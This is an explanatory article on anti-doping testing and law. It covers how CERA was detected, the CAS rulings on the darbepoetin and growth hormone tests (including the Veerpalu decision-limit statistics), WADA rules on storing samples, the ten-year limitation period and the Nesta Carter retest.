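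A year was still long enough to affect major races. Stokes (2008) pointed out in *CERA's shadow casts doubt* that Roche had planned to start selling the drug in Germany and Britain as soon as the European Union approved it in July 2007. Riders might therefore have used it at that autumn's Tour of Spain and world championships. Audran said the drug reached the market later, at the start of 2008, but that was still six months before Riccò's positive test. He also said that riders had used it at the Giro d'Italia, Italy's main stage race, in May 2008. Kohl said he had first heard of the drug in 2007.

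Testers could have investigated this by retesting older samples. According to Stokes, by December 2008 nobody had tested a sample from before that summer for CERA. The Giro's director had ruled out retesting, although Riccò and another rider who later tested positive, Emanuele Sella, had both excelled in that race. The UCI asked for the samples, but its president said that laboratories had to keep urine for only three months. The number of riders who used CERA before the Tour therefore can't be known, and the lack of earlier positives is not evidence that few did.

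Having the molecule early gave laboratories a head start on the chemistry, but they didn't have a blood test they were ready to defend until after the race. WADA's claim is fair if it means that testers knew what to look for before the drug went on sale, but misleading if it means that they could have caught users from the first day.

In the 2003 case of tetrahydrogestrinone (THG), a steroid designed to escape the standard tests, the testers started from a much weaker position because they did not know the drug existed. Then an athletics coach anonymously sent the US Anti-Doping Agency a used syringe. A laboratory in Los Angeles identified the drug from the residue and developed a test. The agency retested stored urine from that summer before announcing the discovery in October, so users had no warning.

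The French agency announced its first CERA case before it had tested the stored blood. It had little choice, since staying silent would have let a rider it knew to be positive keep competing in the Tour. It lost little by announcing early, because it could still test the stored samples. In both cases, testers obtained the drug, learned to recognise it and then looked for it in samples from people who had not expected the test. A cooperative manufacturer can provide the drug years in advance, while an informant may provide it only after athletes have been using it for some time.

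### How long the surprise lasted

Athletes who had already injected CERA could still be caught after the news about Riccò, for as long as the drug stayed in their blood. Brown reports in *Sella unsatisfied despite shortened ban* that Sella tested positive for CERA after testers visited his home on 23 July 2008, six days after the news. Rebellin gave his positive sample 19 days after it. Both intervals fall within the detection windows measured in Lausanne, so either man could have stopped using CERA on 17 July and still tested positive. The dates also don't rule out that they carried on, trusting that testers would not look for CERA in blood.

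A reasonable estimate is that CERA stays detectable for about a month after an injection. The Lausanne and Beijing studies both found it in some volunteers' blood more than three weeks after one injection, and Salamin and colleagues inferred a window of over 30 days for the athlete whose urine tested negative. Drugs that leave the body faster are detectable for much less time. In Kohler and colleagues' study, a urine test could distinguish epoetin delta, another synthetic EPO, from the natural hormone for only four days after an injection. Users of such a drug who stopped taking it when they read about the first case could have tested negative within a week.

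Once that period had passed, CERA was an ordinary banned drug with a known test. Lamon and colleagues expected the ELISA to prevent its use, and Roche's spokeswoman hoped that demand from athletes would fall. But some athletes kept taking it. Salamin and colleagues report that 12 riders tested positive for CERA at a stage race in Costa Rica in 2017. In 2024 it accounted for 24 per cent of the Lausanne laboratory's adverse findings for EPO-type drugs. Salamin's group suggests that athletes still take CERA because testers collect far more urine than blood.

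Publicity about a test does not help athletes whose samples are already in storage. In 2009 Bordry said that the French agency would retest samples from the 2008 Tour for CERA. According to Cycling Weekly's *2008 Tour samples to be tested for CERA*, the agency had warned about 15 riders before the 2009 race began.

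## Defending a detection method before the Court of Arbitration for Sport

Athletes who test positive can challenge the detection method before a hearing panel, and these disputes usually end at CAS. CAS has accepted the tests for darbepoetin (a relative of EPO), CERA and growth hormone. But in 2013 it cleared the skier Andrus Veerpalu because his federation could not show that WADA had set the growth hormone test's decision limits correctly.

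### What a panel must presume

Under Article 3.2.1 of the World Anti-Doping Code, analytical methods and decision limits are presumed to be scientifically valid if they have been peer reviewed or if WADA approved them after scientific consultation. The wording is the same in the 2021 and 2027 editions. The article does not specify which scientists WADA must consult or what it must show them.

An athlete can argue that a method meets neither condition, or that it is unsound even though it meets one. Either way, the athlete must first notify WADA of the challenge and its basis. A hearing body may also notify WADA on its own initiative. Within ten days of receiving the notice and the case file, WADA has the right to join the case as a party, appear as a friend of the court or provide evidence in some other way. If the case is before CAS, WADA can also require the panel to appoint a scientific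 expert to help assess the challenge. The article gives athletes no equivalent right. To rebut the presumption, they must show that the method is more likely than not unsound.

Under Article 3.2.2, laboratories are also presumed to have followed the laboratory standard. An athlete can rebut this presumption by proving a departure from the standard that "could reasonably have caused" the adverse finding. The anti-doping organisation must then prove to the panel's comfortable satisfaction that the departure did not cause it. An athlete would use this article to challenge a mistake in handling a particular sample, while Article 3.2.1 covers the design of the test.

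The 2027 edition does change some nearby comments. Under a new one, even a "fundamental" breach of a standard cannot invalidate a finding unless the breach could reasonably have caused it. Another addition excludes lie-detector results as scientific evidence.

The CAS awards on darbepoetin and growth hormone applied older rules, which presumed only that laboratories had followed proper procedures, so the sports body had to prove that the method itself was reliable. Veerpalu won under those rules, and an athlete making the same arguments today would have a harder case.

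### New tests for darbepoetin and CERA

At the Salt Lake City Winter Olympics in February 2002, the laboratory found darbepoetin in the urine of three cross-country skiers: Johann Muehlegg, who competed for Spain, and the Russians Larissa Lazutina and Olga Danilova. Darbepoetin is a modified form of EPO that stays in the blood longer. The American company Amgen had begun selling it as Aranesp only the year before. The IOC's list of banned substances did not name it but banned "analogues and mimetics" of EPO. The Court of Arbitration for Sport held in *CAS 2002/A/374 Muehlegg v/IOC* that darbepoetin was covered because it had the same effect on the body as EPO.

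The laboratory used isoelectric focusing, the existing urine test for EPO. Darbepoetin carries more negative charge than natural EPO, so its bands gather at the acidic end of the gel. Before the Games, Steve Elliott, the Amgen scientist who invented the drug, had told the laboratory's director, Don Catlin, what pattern to expect, and Muehlegg's bands matched it. The panel accepted Elliott's evidence that Amgen had deliberately given darbepoetin its distinctive position on the gel.

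The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) decided Lazutina's case first, in *CAS 2002/A/370 Lazutina v/ IOC*. Her expert, Nikolay Durmanov, objected that scientists had not validated the method, meaning that they had not published it and discussed it enough in medical circles. He did not consider approval at meetings of anti-doping specialists a substitute. The panel preferred the evidence of Catlin and Elliott and found the method scientifically sound. It did not explain how much publication a new test needs.

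Both witnesses the panel preferred had a connection to the test or the drug, but Lazutina's side offered little to counter their evidence. Durmanov's written statement consisted of questions instead of an opinion on whether the method worked. Her lawyers tried to call another expert after the deadline and would not say what he would add. Lazutina did not testify. She later appealed to the Swiss Federal Tribunal, which dismissed her case, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *2002/A/370* (2002), an entry in its database of awards.

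Muehlegg's lawyers found more specific weaknesses. Catlin admitted that the temporary laboratory's accreditation had not covered the EPO method during the Games. In June 2002, his permanent laboratory in Los Angeles became the first in the world to obtain that accreditation. The Muehlegg panel held that the gap was "not fatal", because the laboratory had followed the prevailing standards of the scientific community and was helping to set them.

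Muehlegg's experts also pointed out that nobody had set a threshold for darbepoetin. For ordinary synthetic EPO, laboratories reported a positive only if more than 80 per cent of the bands lay at the basic end of the gel, since natural EPO can overlap with it. The experts argued that someone's natural EPO might likewise fall almost entirely at the acidic end. The panel conceded that it could not absolutely exclude some overlap, but was comfortably satisfied that significant overlap was unlikely. It relied on Elliott's prediction and on two small studies Catlin carried out after the Games, so the IOC could defend the test partly with evidence that did not exist when Muehlegg gave his sample.

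The panel was stricter about combining evidence. Before the urine test, the laboratory had screened the athletes' blood with a score that indicates unusual production of red blood cells. Muehlegg scored 2.9, above the threshold of 2.55. The panel accepted the score as a way to choose whose urine to test, but refused to count it as support for the urine result, which had to be sufficient by itself.

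CAS also accepted the CERA test, in Davide Rebellin's case. CERA and darbepoetin are both artificial, so a laboratory only has to identify the drug correctly. Everyone produces growth hormone, so a laboratory testing for it must also use statistics to show that the result is too unusual to be natural.

### The growth hormone test and Andrus Veerpalu

A doping control officer took blood from Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier with two Olympic gold medals, on 29 January 2011. The anti-doping laboratory in Cologne reported synthetic growth hormone in the sample, and he retired on 23 February, the day the world championships opened. The International Ski Federation (FIS) banned him for three years. Its doping panel said it was in no position to review a method WADA had approved. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) reviewed the method and gave its decision in March 2013, in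 *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation*.

The test for synthetic growth hormone measures the ratio between different forms of the hormone. The pituitary gland produces a mixture of forms, while the synthetic hormone consists of only one, with a molecular weight of 22 kilodaltons, so an injection raises the ratio of this form to the others. Measuring the total amount of hormone would not reveal doping, because the gland releases it in about ten pulses a day and the level in the blood can vary 500-fold. The laboratory measures the ratio with two kits that use different antibodies, and each kit has its own decision limit. A violation required both the A and the B sample to exceed the limits on both kits.

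Veerpalu's readings were all above WADA's limits for men, but one was much closer to the limit than the others. The table also shows the readings of the German cyclist Patrick Sinkewitz and the Finnish skier Juha Lallukka, whose cases CAS decided later.

| | Kit 1 | Kit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision limit, 2010 | 1.81 | 1.68 |
| Decision limit, 2014 | 1.81 | 1.87 |
| Veerpalu, A sample | 2.62 | 3.07 |
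| Veerpalu, B sample | 2.73 | 2.00 |
| Sinkewitz, A sample | 2.45 | 2.43 |
| Sinkewitz, B sample | 3.16 | 2.34 |
| Lallukka, A sample | 3.74 | 2.82 |
| Lallukka, B sample | 3.44 | 2.65 |

The Court of Arbitration for Sport accepted the test itself. Veerpalu's experts argued that the ratio was unstable and that hard training or altitude could raise it. The panel agreed that exercise might raise the ratio somewhat, but not enough to undermine the test. It preferred the more recent studies that FIS cited, and rejected a claim that the antibodies detected other proteins.

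Other objections concerned the test kits and the scientists who made them. The kits were labelled "for research use only", but the panel accepted that this reflected American rules on medical devices. The scientists had also developed the test and appeared as expert witnesses for FIS, and Veerpalu argued that they would lose money if the panel rejected it. FIS replied that they had started making the kits because the only previous manufacturer had withdrawn. The panel thought it highly unlikely that they would risk their reputations by hiding faults. That is not very reassuring, since a scientist can be honest and still overestimate their own test.

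Veerpalu also asked why the kit 2 reading fell from 3.07 to 2.00 between the two halves of his sample. His experts said that the difference exceeded a 20 per cent limit in WADA's guidelines. FIS answered that this limit applied to the laboratory's control samples, not to the two halves of an athlete's sample. The panel found Veerpalu's argument too unclear to accept. The drop still mattered because it left one of the four necessary readings near the decision limit.

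### Why the panel rejected the decision limits

WADA wanted limits that only one clean athlete in 10,000 would exceed. It started in 2009 with 300 samples from the world athletics championships and the German anti-doping agency. It analysed the samples of African and Caucasian athletes separately because the African group tended to have higher ratios. WADA then left out samples containing very little growth hormone. For each group, it fitted a statistical curve to the men's ratios and calculated the ratio that one man in 10,000 would exceed.

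The African group gave the higher limits, and WADA applied these to everyone. Two curves, the lognormal and gamma distributions, fitted the data, and WADA chose the lognormal because it gave higher limits. Both choices favoured athletes, since fewer people test positive under a higher limit. But they also meant that the published limits were based on samples from only 45 African men for kit 1 and 48 for kit 2.

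WADA then checked the limits against samples from routine testing. The numbers in the table are for men.

| Study | Samples, kit 1 | Samples, kit 2 | Distribution used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial study, 2009 | 154, of which 45 set the limit | 165, of which 48 set the limit | Lognormal |
| First check, 2009–10, combined with initial study | 801 | 142 | Gamma |
| Second check, 2010–11 | 1,297 | 352 | Gamma |

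WADA switched from the lognormal curve to the gamma curve because the lognormal no longer fitted well. With the gamma curve, the checks suggested that the published limits were high enough, and WADA left them unchanged. The Veerpalu panel believed that the lognormal curve would have produced significantly higher limits. It accepted that the lognormal fitted poorly, but was not convinced that the gamma curve was free of problems. It also observed that the real distribution among humans should not change from one study to the next.

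FIS made matters worse by explaining the calculations incorrectly. A WADA scientist, Osquel Barroso, had written that the limits came from the lognormal curve, which he said was the appropriate one. Another expert told the hearing that the larger set of samples also fitted that curve. FIS disclosed the change to the gamma curve only in December 2012, six months after the hearing, when it answered the panel's second set of written questions. The panel did not think that FIS or WADA had tried to mislead it, but it could no longer be confident that it understood how WADA had set the limits.

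The panel also could not tell which samples WADA had excluded, or whether it had been right to exclude them. For example, WADA had excluded seven samples from the second check because they were suspicious, came from athletes known to have used the hormone or had arrived in bad condition. It is sensible to exclude dopers from a reference group, but the limit becomes too low if clean athletes with unusually high ratios are excluded too. The panel recommended that future studies record a reason for each exclusion.

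Peer review might have resolved some of these doubts. The panel relied on a peer-reviewed 2009 paper on how the test worked when it accepted the method. But FIS produced no evidence that independent reviewers had examined the calculation of the limits, so the panel had to depend on explanations from FIS and WADA that had already changed.

The panel concluded that the limit for kit 2, and possibly the one for kit 1, was unreliable. Veerpalu's B sample might have been negative under a correct limit for kit 2. The panel overturned his ban and ordered FIS to pay him 10,000 Swiss francs towards his costs. It stressed that the limits might still prove right, and said that many factors in the case suggested he had used growth hormone.

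### What a decision limit means over many tests

An invented example shows why 48 samples are too few. Suppose that the median ratio among clean men is 0.8 and that the ratios follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. Suppose also that the standard deviation of those logarithms, a measure of their spread, is 0.2. On a bell curve, one value in 10,000 lies more than 3.72 standard deviations above the middle. The limit is therefore:

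0.8 × e^(3.72 × 0.2) = 1.68

This is the same as WADA's 2010 limit for kit 2. But testers have to estimate the true spread. If their estimate from 48 men is 0.2, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.25.

| True spread | Correct limit for one in 10,000 | Clean men above 1.68, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 1.51 | Fewer than 0.1 |
| 0.20 | 1.68 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.03 | 15 |

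At the upper end, the limit of 1.68 would flag about 15 times as many clean men as intended, and the correct limit would be slightly above 2.00, the reading in Veerpalu's B sample. This example also assumes that the testers chose the right type of curve. They cannot check its shape far out in the tail with 48 samples, because a value that occurs once in 10,000 people would probably not appear among them.

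Requiring four high readings makes a false violation less likely than a false reading on one kit, though it is hard to estimate by how much. The combined risk would be tiny if the four readings were independent, but they all come from the same person's blood. Someone with a naturally unusual ratio would probably have high readings on both kits and in both samples.

If the whole test has a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, laboratories that analyse 10,000 clean samples should expect one false positive, and have a 63 per cent chance of at least one. At a rate of 15 in 10,000, they should expect 15.

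FIS told the Court of Arbitration for Sport that laboratories had carried out more than 10,000 growth hormone tests, with 12 adverse findings. Four of the athletes had admitted using the hormone, one had a medical exemption for it, and three had accepted the result. The other four cases were still open. If those four were all mistakes and the other eight findings were genuine, the observed false-positive rate would be about 4 in 10,000. Allowing for chance, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9 in 10,000.

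These results make a very high error rate unlikely, but they cannot establish a rate as low as one in 10,000. Veerpalu also disputed that the eight were all genuine, arguing that some athletes might have confessed to get a shorter ban or accepted the result because they could not afford to fight it.

The false-positive rate is also different from the chance that a particular positive is wrong. If one of 12 findings were expected to be wrong, each would have, on average, about an 8 per cent chance of being wrong, even though only 0.01 per cent of clean samples tested positive. That chance would be lower for an athlete with an extremely high ratio and higher for one close to the limit.

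Testing the same athlete repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive. The biostatistician Donald Berry made this criticism in the journal Nature in 2008, in an article about the American cyclist Floyd Landis, who had given eight pairs of samples during the 2006 Tour de France. If each test has a 1 per cent chance of a false positive, a clean rider tested eight times has about an 8 per cent chance of at least one. If the rate is one in 10,000, that chance falls to less than 0.1 per cent. A high enough decision limit can therefore keep the risk from repeated tests small, provided that testers know the true error rate. Berry complained that they had not published the studies needed to establish it.

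### How WADA won the Lallukka case

In response to the Veerpalu award, WADA asked two teams of statisticians, one at McGill University in Montreal and one at Descartes University in Paris, to recalculate the limits. The outcome of Lallukka's case depended on their work. He had tested positive in September 2011, and the Finnish anti-doping agency's supervisory board waited for the Veerpalu award before clearing him in June 2013. The agency appealed to the Finnish Sports Arbitration Board and submitted the McGill study. The arbitration board dismissed the appeal in December because other scientists had not yet examined the study and WADA had not yet settled on new limits.

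WADA then appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). By June 2014 the two teams had combined their work in a paper that had passed peer review, and WADA had published new limits. *CAS 2014/A/3488 World Anti-Doping Agency v. Mr Juha Lallukka* found that the paper answered each of the earlier panel's concerns.

The paper used 21,943 ratios from routine tests between 2009 and 2013. The men's data included 10,155 ratios from kit 1 and 5,092 from kit 2, compared with 352 from kit 2 in WADA's last check before the Veerpalu award. The statisticians reported excluding data from nine athletes who had admitted using growth hormone or accepted a sanction without challenging the result. They kept the results of three men who were contesting their cases, however extreme the values looked. Including such values tends to raise the limit, which favours athletes.

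The limit for kit 1 did not change, but the limit for kit 2 rose from 1.68 to 1.87, so the Veerpalu panel had been right to doubt kit 2 in particular. Veerpalu's lowest reading, 2.00, would still have exceeded the new limit. This does not mean the panel should have upheld his ban, because FIS had to prove its case with the evidence available then.

Lallukka's ratios were also much further above the limits. The Lallukka panel compared them with those of Sinkewitz, whom another CAS panel had found guilty in February 2014. That panel had asked experts whether Sinkewitz's ratios showed doping even if it ignored the published limits. The German anti-doping agency's experts said they clearly did, while Sinkewitz's experts said only that there were too few data to rule out a false positive. The Sinkewitz panel sided with the agency's experts and distinguished the case from Veerpalu's, where one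 reading had been close to the limit.

The Sinkewitz panel also held that decision limits are recommendations to laboratories about which results to report, not definitions of doping, and that a ratio below the limit is not automatically permitted. This helped WADA against Lallukka, who objected to WADA applying 2014 limits to a 2011 sample. The panel in his case answered that the new limits and the paper were evidence, to which the ban on retroactive rules does not apply. His ratios also exceeded both the old and the new limits.

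Lallukka suggested that his ratios might have a physiological explanation, but offered no evidence of one. WADA pointed out that his ratio on kit 1 had fallen to 1.86 by August 2012 and argued that a person's natural ratio should not change so much. That argument is weakened because 1.86 was itself slightly above the limit for kit 1. If it was his natural level, he was one of the rare clean men the kit would flag. But the 2012 ratio was still only about half of his 2011 reading.

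### Whether athletes may see how a test works

Whether a detection method is reliable is a separate question from whether an athlete is entitled to information about it. Supporters of confidential testing would confuse the two if they cited these awards to show that secrecy has withstood legal challenge. Among the growth hormone and darbepoetin awards, only in Veerpalu's did the panel give reasons for its decision on access to information.

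Veerpalu's experts had asked WADA and the producers of the growth hormone test for sample kits, data on the kits' components and documents on how the scientists had developed them, but were refused. During the appeal, CAS told FIS to produce all the documents the Cologne laboratory had relied on to validate the test. FIS produced several, but Veerpalu said they were not enough for an independent review. He also asked for details of the antibodies, the reference samples and the blood samples used to set the decision limits. He argued that withholding the information violated his right to be heard under the Swiss constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights.

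FIS replied that independent experts and accredited laboratories had checked the test for WADA, and that if anyone could buy the kits, doctors and athletes could work out how to dope without being detected. The Court of Arbitration for Sport accepted this balance between secrecy and outside checking. It noted that a peer-reviewed article had already disclosed the essential elements of the test. No rule required publication of the underlying data, the court added, so withholding them could not breach Veerpalu's right to be heard.

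The ruling supports confidentiality, but its scope is narrow. It allowed WADA to withhold kits and data for a test whose basic workings were public, and does not establish that a panel would accept a wholly secret method. The panel's last argument is also weak, because WADA writes the rules on what it must publish. The absence of a rule requiring publication therefore cannot by itself show that a hearing was fair.

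The same panel cleared Veerpalu largely because FIS had not explained the decision limits well enough. It held the gaps against FIS, which had to prove that the limits were reliable, but did not say that Veerpalu had a right to the missing information. A sports body could therefore withhold its calculations, but risked losing the case. The presumption in Article 3.2.1 now reduces that risk, because the athlete has to find the fault first, possibly without seeing the calculations.

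The darbepoetin awards contain much less about disclosure. Muehlegg's lawyers repeatedly asked for documents until July 2002, when the Court of Arbitration for Sport told them they had received everything that could be produced. The court later refused to admit new material from the Lausanne laboratory. In its award, the court did not discuss whether a need for secrecy could justify withholding evidence. Lazutina's expert complained that the method had not been published enough, which is different from complaining that a particular document was withheld.

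WADA won against Lallukka after making more information public, so his case does little to support secrecy. It also shows how much a challenge depends on money. Lallukka said he could not afford to substantiate his criticisms of the new study. CAS granted him legal aid for a hearing, including the cost of experts, but refused a further request. He chose to have the case decided on written submissions instead, and did not respond when the panel invited him to comment on the final version of the study.

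Accredited laboratories may not testify directly for athletes, but several outside scientists, including researchers from the University of Tartu, helped Veerpalu. Even so, the switch between the two curves emerged only after the panel had sent FIS two rounds of written questions.

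## Storing samples and the ten-year limit on using them

Testers can apply a new detection method to samples that athletes gave before it existed, if the samples have been kept. Laboratories may discard a negative urine sample three months after reporting the result, so an anti-doping organisation can retest it years later only if it is kept in long-term storage. The organisation must notify the athlete of any violation within ten years.

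### Who may order storage and a retest

Under Article 6.6 of the 2027 Code, WADA and the organisation that ordered a sample's collection can each order a retest without the other's agreement. Any other organisation with authority to test the athlete needs permission from one of them, and must handle any case that follows. For example, if an international federation refused to let a national agency retest urine that the federation had collected at a world championships, the agency could ask WADA.

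WADA's power is a safeguard against organisations that would rather not retest samples, since a federation may lose one of its champions if a retest is positive. WADA can also seize stored samples, and under Article 6.8 an athlete can't escape a violation by arguing that WADA had no good reason to seize them.

Once an organisation has told an athlete that a sample is the basis for a charge, it needs the consent of the athlete or a hearing body to analyse the sample further while the case is under way. When the case is over, it may retest the sample for other substances.

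Whoever orders the storage or the retest pays for it. A laboratory may store samples at its own expense, but it must tell the organisation and still needs approval to retest them.

The IOC has paid for some storage that other organisations might not have funded. According to its *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme*, the IOC has kept samples from every Games since Athens in 2004. Before the Tokyo Games, it also approved up to 5 million US dollars to store, for up to ten years, samples that federations and national agencies had collected in the run-up. These pre-Games samples may reveal more than samples from the Games, because an athlete can use a drug in training and stop in time to test negative at the event. WADA (2020) welcomed the scheme and noted that the IOC would also pay to move the samples. The ITA runs the scheme, and since 2019 it has also chosen which Olympic samples to retest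 and managed the resulting cases.

### What organisations must keep

WADA's *International Standard for Testing* (2025), which applies from 1 January 2027, requires every anti-doping organisation to have a written strategy for keeping samples and the documents about their collection. The 2021 edition already required a written strategy. Under Article 4.9 of the new edition, organisations must set aside enough money to carry it out. When they decide what to store or retest, they must give priority to:

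- recommendations from the laboratory or from the experts who review the Athlete Biological Passport, a record of an athlete's blood and steroid values over time;
- samples that those experts may need to analyse later;
- new or better detection methods that suit the athlete or sport;
- athletes who meet the standard's criteria for priority testing;
- podium finishes, records and unexpected performances;
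- any other information that justifies storage or a retest.

If an organisation disagrees with passport experts' advice to store a sample, the standard recommends that it discuss the matter with them. If the organisation does not store the sample, it must record its reasons in WADA's database. It must also record its reasons if it discards a sample from long-term storage before the ten years are up without retesting it.

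These records let WADA ask why evidence was not kept. But if nobody recommended storing a sample, Article 4.9 does not require an organisation to explain why it let the laboratory discard the sample after three months. The article also sets no minimum number of samples to keep. An organisation could therefore have a written strategy and still store very few samples.

### How laboratories store samples

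The 2027 laboratory standard from WADA sets minimum storage times, which run from the day the laboratory reports its results.

| Sample | Storage | Minimum after a negative result | Minimum after an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urine | Frozen at −15 °C or colder | 3 months | 6 months |
| Plasma or serum (the liquid part of blood) | Frozen at −15 °C or colder | 3 months | 6 months |
| Dried blood spots | Frozen at −15 °C or colder | 6 months | 6 months |
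| Whole blood | Refrigerated, never frozen | 1 month | 3 months |

If an organisation tells the laboratory in time that a result is in dispute or under investigation, the laboratory must keep both the A and B samples until further notice. Otherwise it may keep them for at most ten years after collection. After that, it may keep a sample only for research or quality checks, and only after removing everything that identifies the athlete. Research also requires the athlete's consent.

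The standard provides for long-term storage of urine, plasma, serum and dried blood spots, but not whole blood, which limits what retests can find. For example, the test for a transfusion of someone else's blood detects foreign red cells, so a laboratory can't run it on frozen serum ten years later.

Samples may stay in the laboratory or move to an outside store, which needs its own accreditation or certification and comparable security. The organisation can also run a store itself or hire a contractor. In each case, the chain-of-custody record must continue for as long as the sample exists.

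Before a sample leaves the laboratory's supervision, staff must protect it against tampering. They can reseal each A bottle or seal the whole box, but each B bottle must have its own seal. If staff have opened a B bottle, they must reseal it in front of the athlete, a representative or an independent witness.

A panel must consider the storage temperature if storing the sample too warm could have caused the adverse finding. For synthetic drugs, poor storage is more likely to hide doping than to cause a false positive, because the drug may break down but won't form in the bottle. Substances that the body makes are harder to judge, because a test that compares two natural compounds could give a misleading ratio if one breaks down faster than the other.

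### Searching old data instead of old urine

Laboratories can also keep the data from their instruments. A mass spectrometer in full-scan mode records signals across a wide range of masses, including signals that nobody can yet interpret. If scientists later discover a new breakdown product of a steroid, a laboratory can search the old files for its signal without thawing the stored samples.

The anti-doping organisation, WADA or the laboratory itself may start such a search. A suspicious signal can lead to a retest but is not itself an adverse finding. Searching the files first saves money and urine, as each retest uses up some of a limited supply. For the same reason, the 2027 standard allows organisations to restrict a retest to particular substances.

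The data contain only what remained in the sample after its original preparation and what the instrument was set to record. An antibody test such as the ELISA for CERA measures only its target, so it leaves no data that could be searched for other drugs. Under the standard, laboratories "may" keep full-scan data for this purpose, but they are not required to.

A signal in an old file can't lead to a retest if the laboratory has discarded the urine, but it might help an organisation decide whom to test next. The Code also lets organisations use testing information to support a charge of using a prohibited substance, which is separate from the charge that a sample contained one. It is uncertain whether a panel would accept old screening data as sufficient proof, since the laboratory would have had no chance to confirm the result.

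### The limitation period

The Code originally gave organisations eight years to start a case. The 2015 edition extended this to ten, and Article 17 of the 2027 edition keeps that limit. The ten years run from the date of the alleged violation. When a charge is based on a sample, this is normally the day the athlete gave it.

The organisation must notify the athlete of the violation, or make a reasonable attempt to, before the ten-year period ends, so an athlete can't avoid a case by being hard to reach. The B sample analysis, the hearing and any appeal can take place later. Retiring doesn't prevent a case either, because the organisation that had authority over the athlete at the time of the violation keeps that authority.

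The table shows how the dates relate for a hypothetical sample from the Rio de Janeiro Olympics, using the minimum storage time from the 2027 standard.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August 2016 | The athlete gives urine and the ten years begin |
| 25 August 2016 | The laboratory reports a negative result |
| 25 November 2016 | The laboratory may discard the sample unless someone has arranged longer storage |
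| Early June 2026 | A retest should start by about now to leave time for confirmation |
| 15 August 2026 | Last safe day to notify the athlete or make a reasonable attempt |
| After 15 August 2026 | Cases already notified can continue, but no new case can start |
| 1 January 2027 | The 2027 Code takes effect and does not reopen the period |

The June date assumes that the work takes about ten weeks, the time between the start of screening in Lausanne and the confirmation of CERA in Davide Rebellin's A sample from Beijing. A laboratory could work faster on a single sample, but an organisation that leaves all its retests to the final summer risks finding a drug too late to act.

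The limitation period may change while a sample is in storage. Article 27.2 of the 2027 Code treats the limitation period as procedural, so a new period applies to old violations unless the previous period has already run out.

The case of Tatyana Andrianova, a Russian middle-distance runner, illustrates the difference. According to CAS's *Re-analysis of sample collected in 2005* (2016), she gave a sample at the world athletics championships in Helsinki on 9 August 2005, and the first analysis found nothing. The Lausanne laboratory stored the sample, retested it on 6 August 2015, three days before the tenth anniversary, and found breakdown products of the steroid stanozolol. The Russian athletics federation banned her, but CAS annulled the decision in April 2016.

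Her case would fail under the transitional rule in the 2027 Code, whatever drug the retest found, because the original eight-year limit expired in August 2013, more than a year before the ten-year limit took effect.

By contrast, the eight-year period for samples from the Beijing Olympics was still running in January 2015, so the same transitional rule could have extended it to August 2018. But the IOC did not increase its storage period from eight years to ten until after the Rio Games, and CAS still gave eight years as the applicable deadline when it decided a Beijing case in 2018. An organisation can miss the benefit of a longer legal limit if it continues to store samples only for the old period.

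### Which rules apply to an old sample

A retest can bring together rules from several different years. The 2027 editions divide them as follows.

| Issue | Rule that applies |
|---|---|
| Whether the substance is prohibited | The Prohibited List in force when the athlete gave the sample |
| Length of a ban and other substantive rules | Rules in force at the time of the violation, unless the panel applies a more lenient later rule |
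| Procedure and limitation period | Current rules, unless the limitation period had already ended |
| How the laboratory analyses the sample | Standards in force at the time of the retest |
| A reporting limit that WADA has since lowered | The older, higher limit |
| A reporting limit that WADA has since raised | The newer, higher limit |

The last two rows cover both decision limits and minimum reporting levels. Article 1.1.2 of the laboratory standard forbids applying lowered limits to old samples. The rule depends on when the new limit took effect, not when the laboratory adopted it. If the amount found in an old sample exceeds only the new limit, the laboratory must report the sample as negative and describe the finding in a comment.

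This protects athletes from a change in the written limit but not from an improvement in the instruments. If WADA lowered the minimum reporting level for a substance from 10 nanograms per millilitre to 5 in 2024, a retest that found 6 in urine from 2020 would still be negative, because the 2020 level applies. A second drug might have no minimum reporting level. In 2020 the laboratory's instrument could detect this drug only above 5 nanograms per millilitre, but a newer one can detect a hundredth of that. If the same urine contained half a nanogram of the drug per millilitre, the retest would produce an adverse finding.

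The outcomes differ because the two athletes would have tested negative in 2020 for different reasons. WADA had told laboratories not to report low levels of the first substance. Any amount of the second was already a violation, but the instruments used then were not sensitive enough to detect the amount in the athlete's sample.

### Nesta Carter's challenge

CAS considered the limits on retesting in the case of Nesta Carter, a sprinter in the Jamaican team that won the 4 × 100 metres relay at the 2008 Beijing Olympics. In 2016 the Lausanne laboratory retested his sample for the IOC, using methods that had not been available in 2008, and found methylhexaneamine, a stimulant. The IOC reported the violation that May, about three months before the eight-year limit expired, and disqualified the whole team in January 2017. Carter's teammates, including Usain Bolt, also lost their gold medals.

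Carter appealed. According to CAS, a three-member panel heard the case in November 2017 and then asked for further written arguments. Carter did not dispute that the laboratory had found the stimulant, but argued that the panel should disregard the result or dismiss the case for other reasons. CAS rejected all his arguments on 31 May 2018 in *CAS 2017/A/4984 Nesta Carter v. International Olympic Committee*.

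The 2008 Prohibited List did not name methylhexaneamine, so Carter argued that punishing him for it violated legal certainty, the principle that rules must be clear in advance. But the List did name a related stimulant, tuaminoheptane, and also covered substances with a similar chemical structure or biological effect. The panel found methylhexaneamine similar enough to be prohibited already.

The panel's reading follows the wording of the List, but Carter's complaint has some merit. According to NBC Sports, he replied that he had not knowingly taken the stimulant and could not have known it was prohibited even if he had. An athlete without training in chemistry would have struggled to infer the ban from the name of a different drug. Under the ruling, general wording gives testers especially broad power when samples are stored, because they can look for a substance that nobody had thought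 to name when the athlete competed.

Carter also argued that the laboratory had no authority to look for substances the IOC had not asked for, and that the retest went against the IOC's public policy. The panel replied that the IOC's letter of instructions did not prevent it from extending the retest. The relevant rule did not limit the types of analysis during the limitation period. The deciding question was whether the substance was present, so long as the laboratory used a valid method fit for purpose.

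The panel also held that a retest may look for a substance that the first laboratory could have found with the methods of the time. It said the programme exists to protect clean competitors, not athletes whose doping the first analysis missed. Testers may therefore use stored samples to correct a laboratory's mistakes as well as to benefit from better methods. The panel did not rule out challenges based on bias, bad faith or a breach of a clearly written and fundamental standard.

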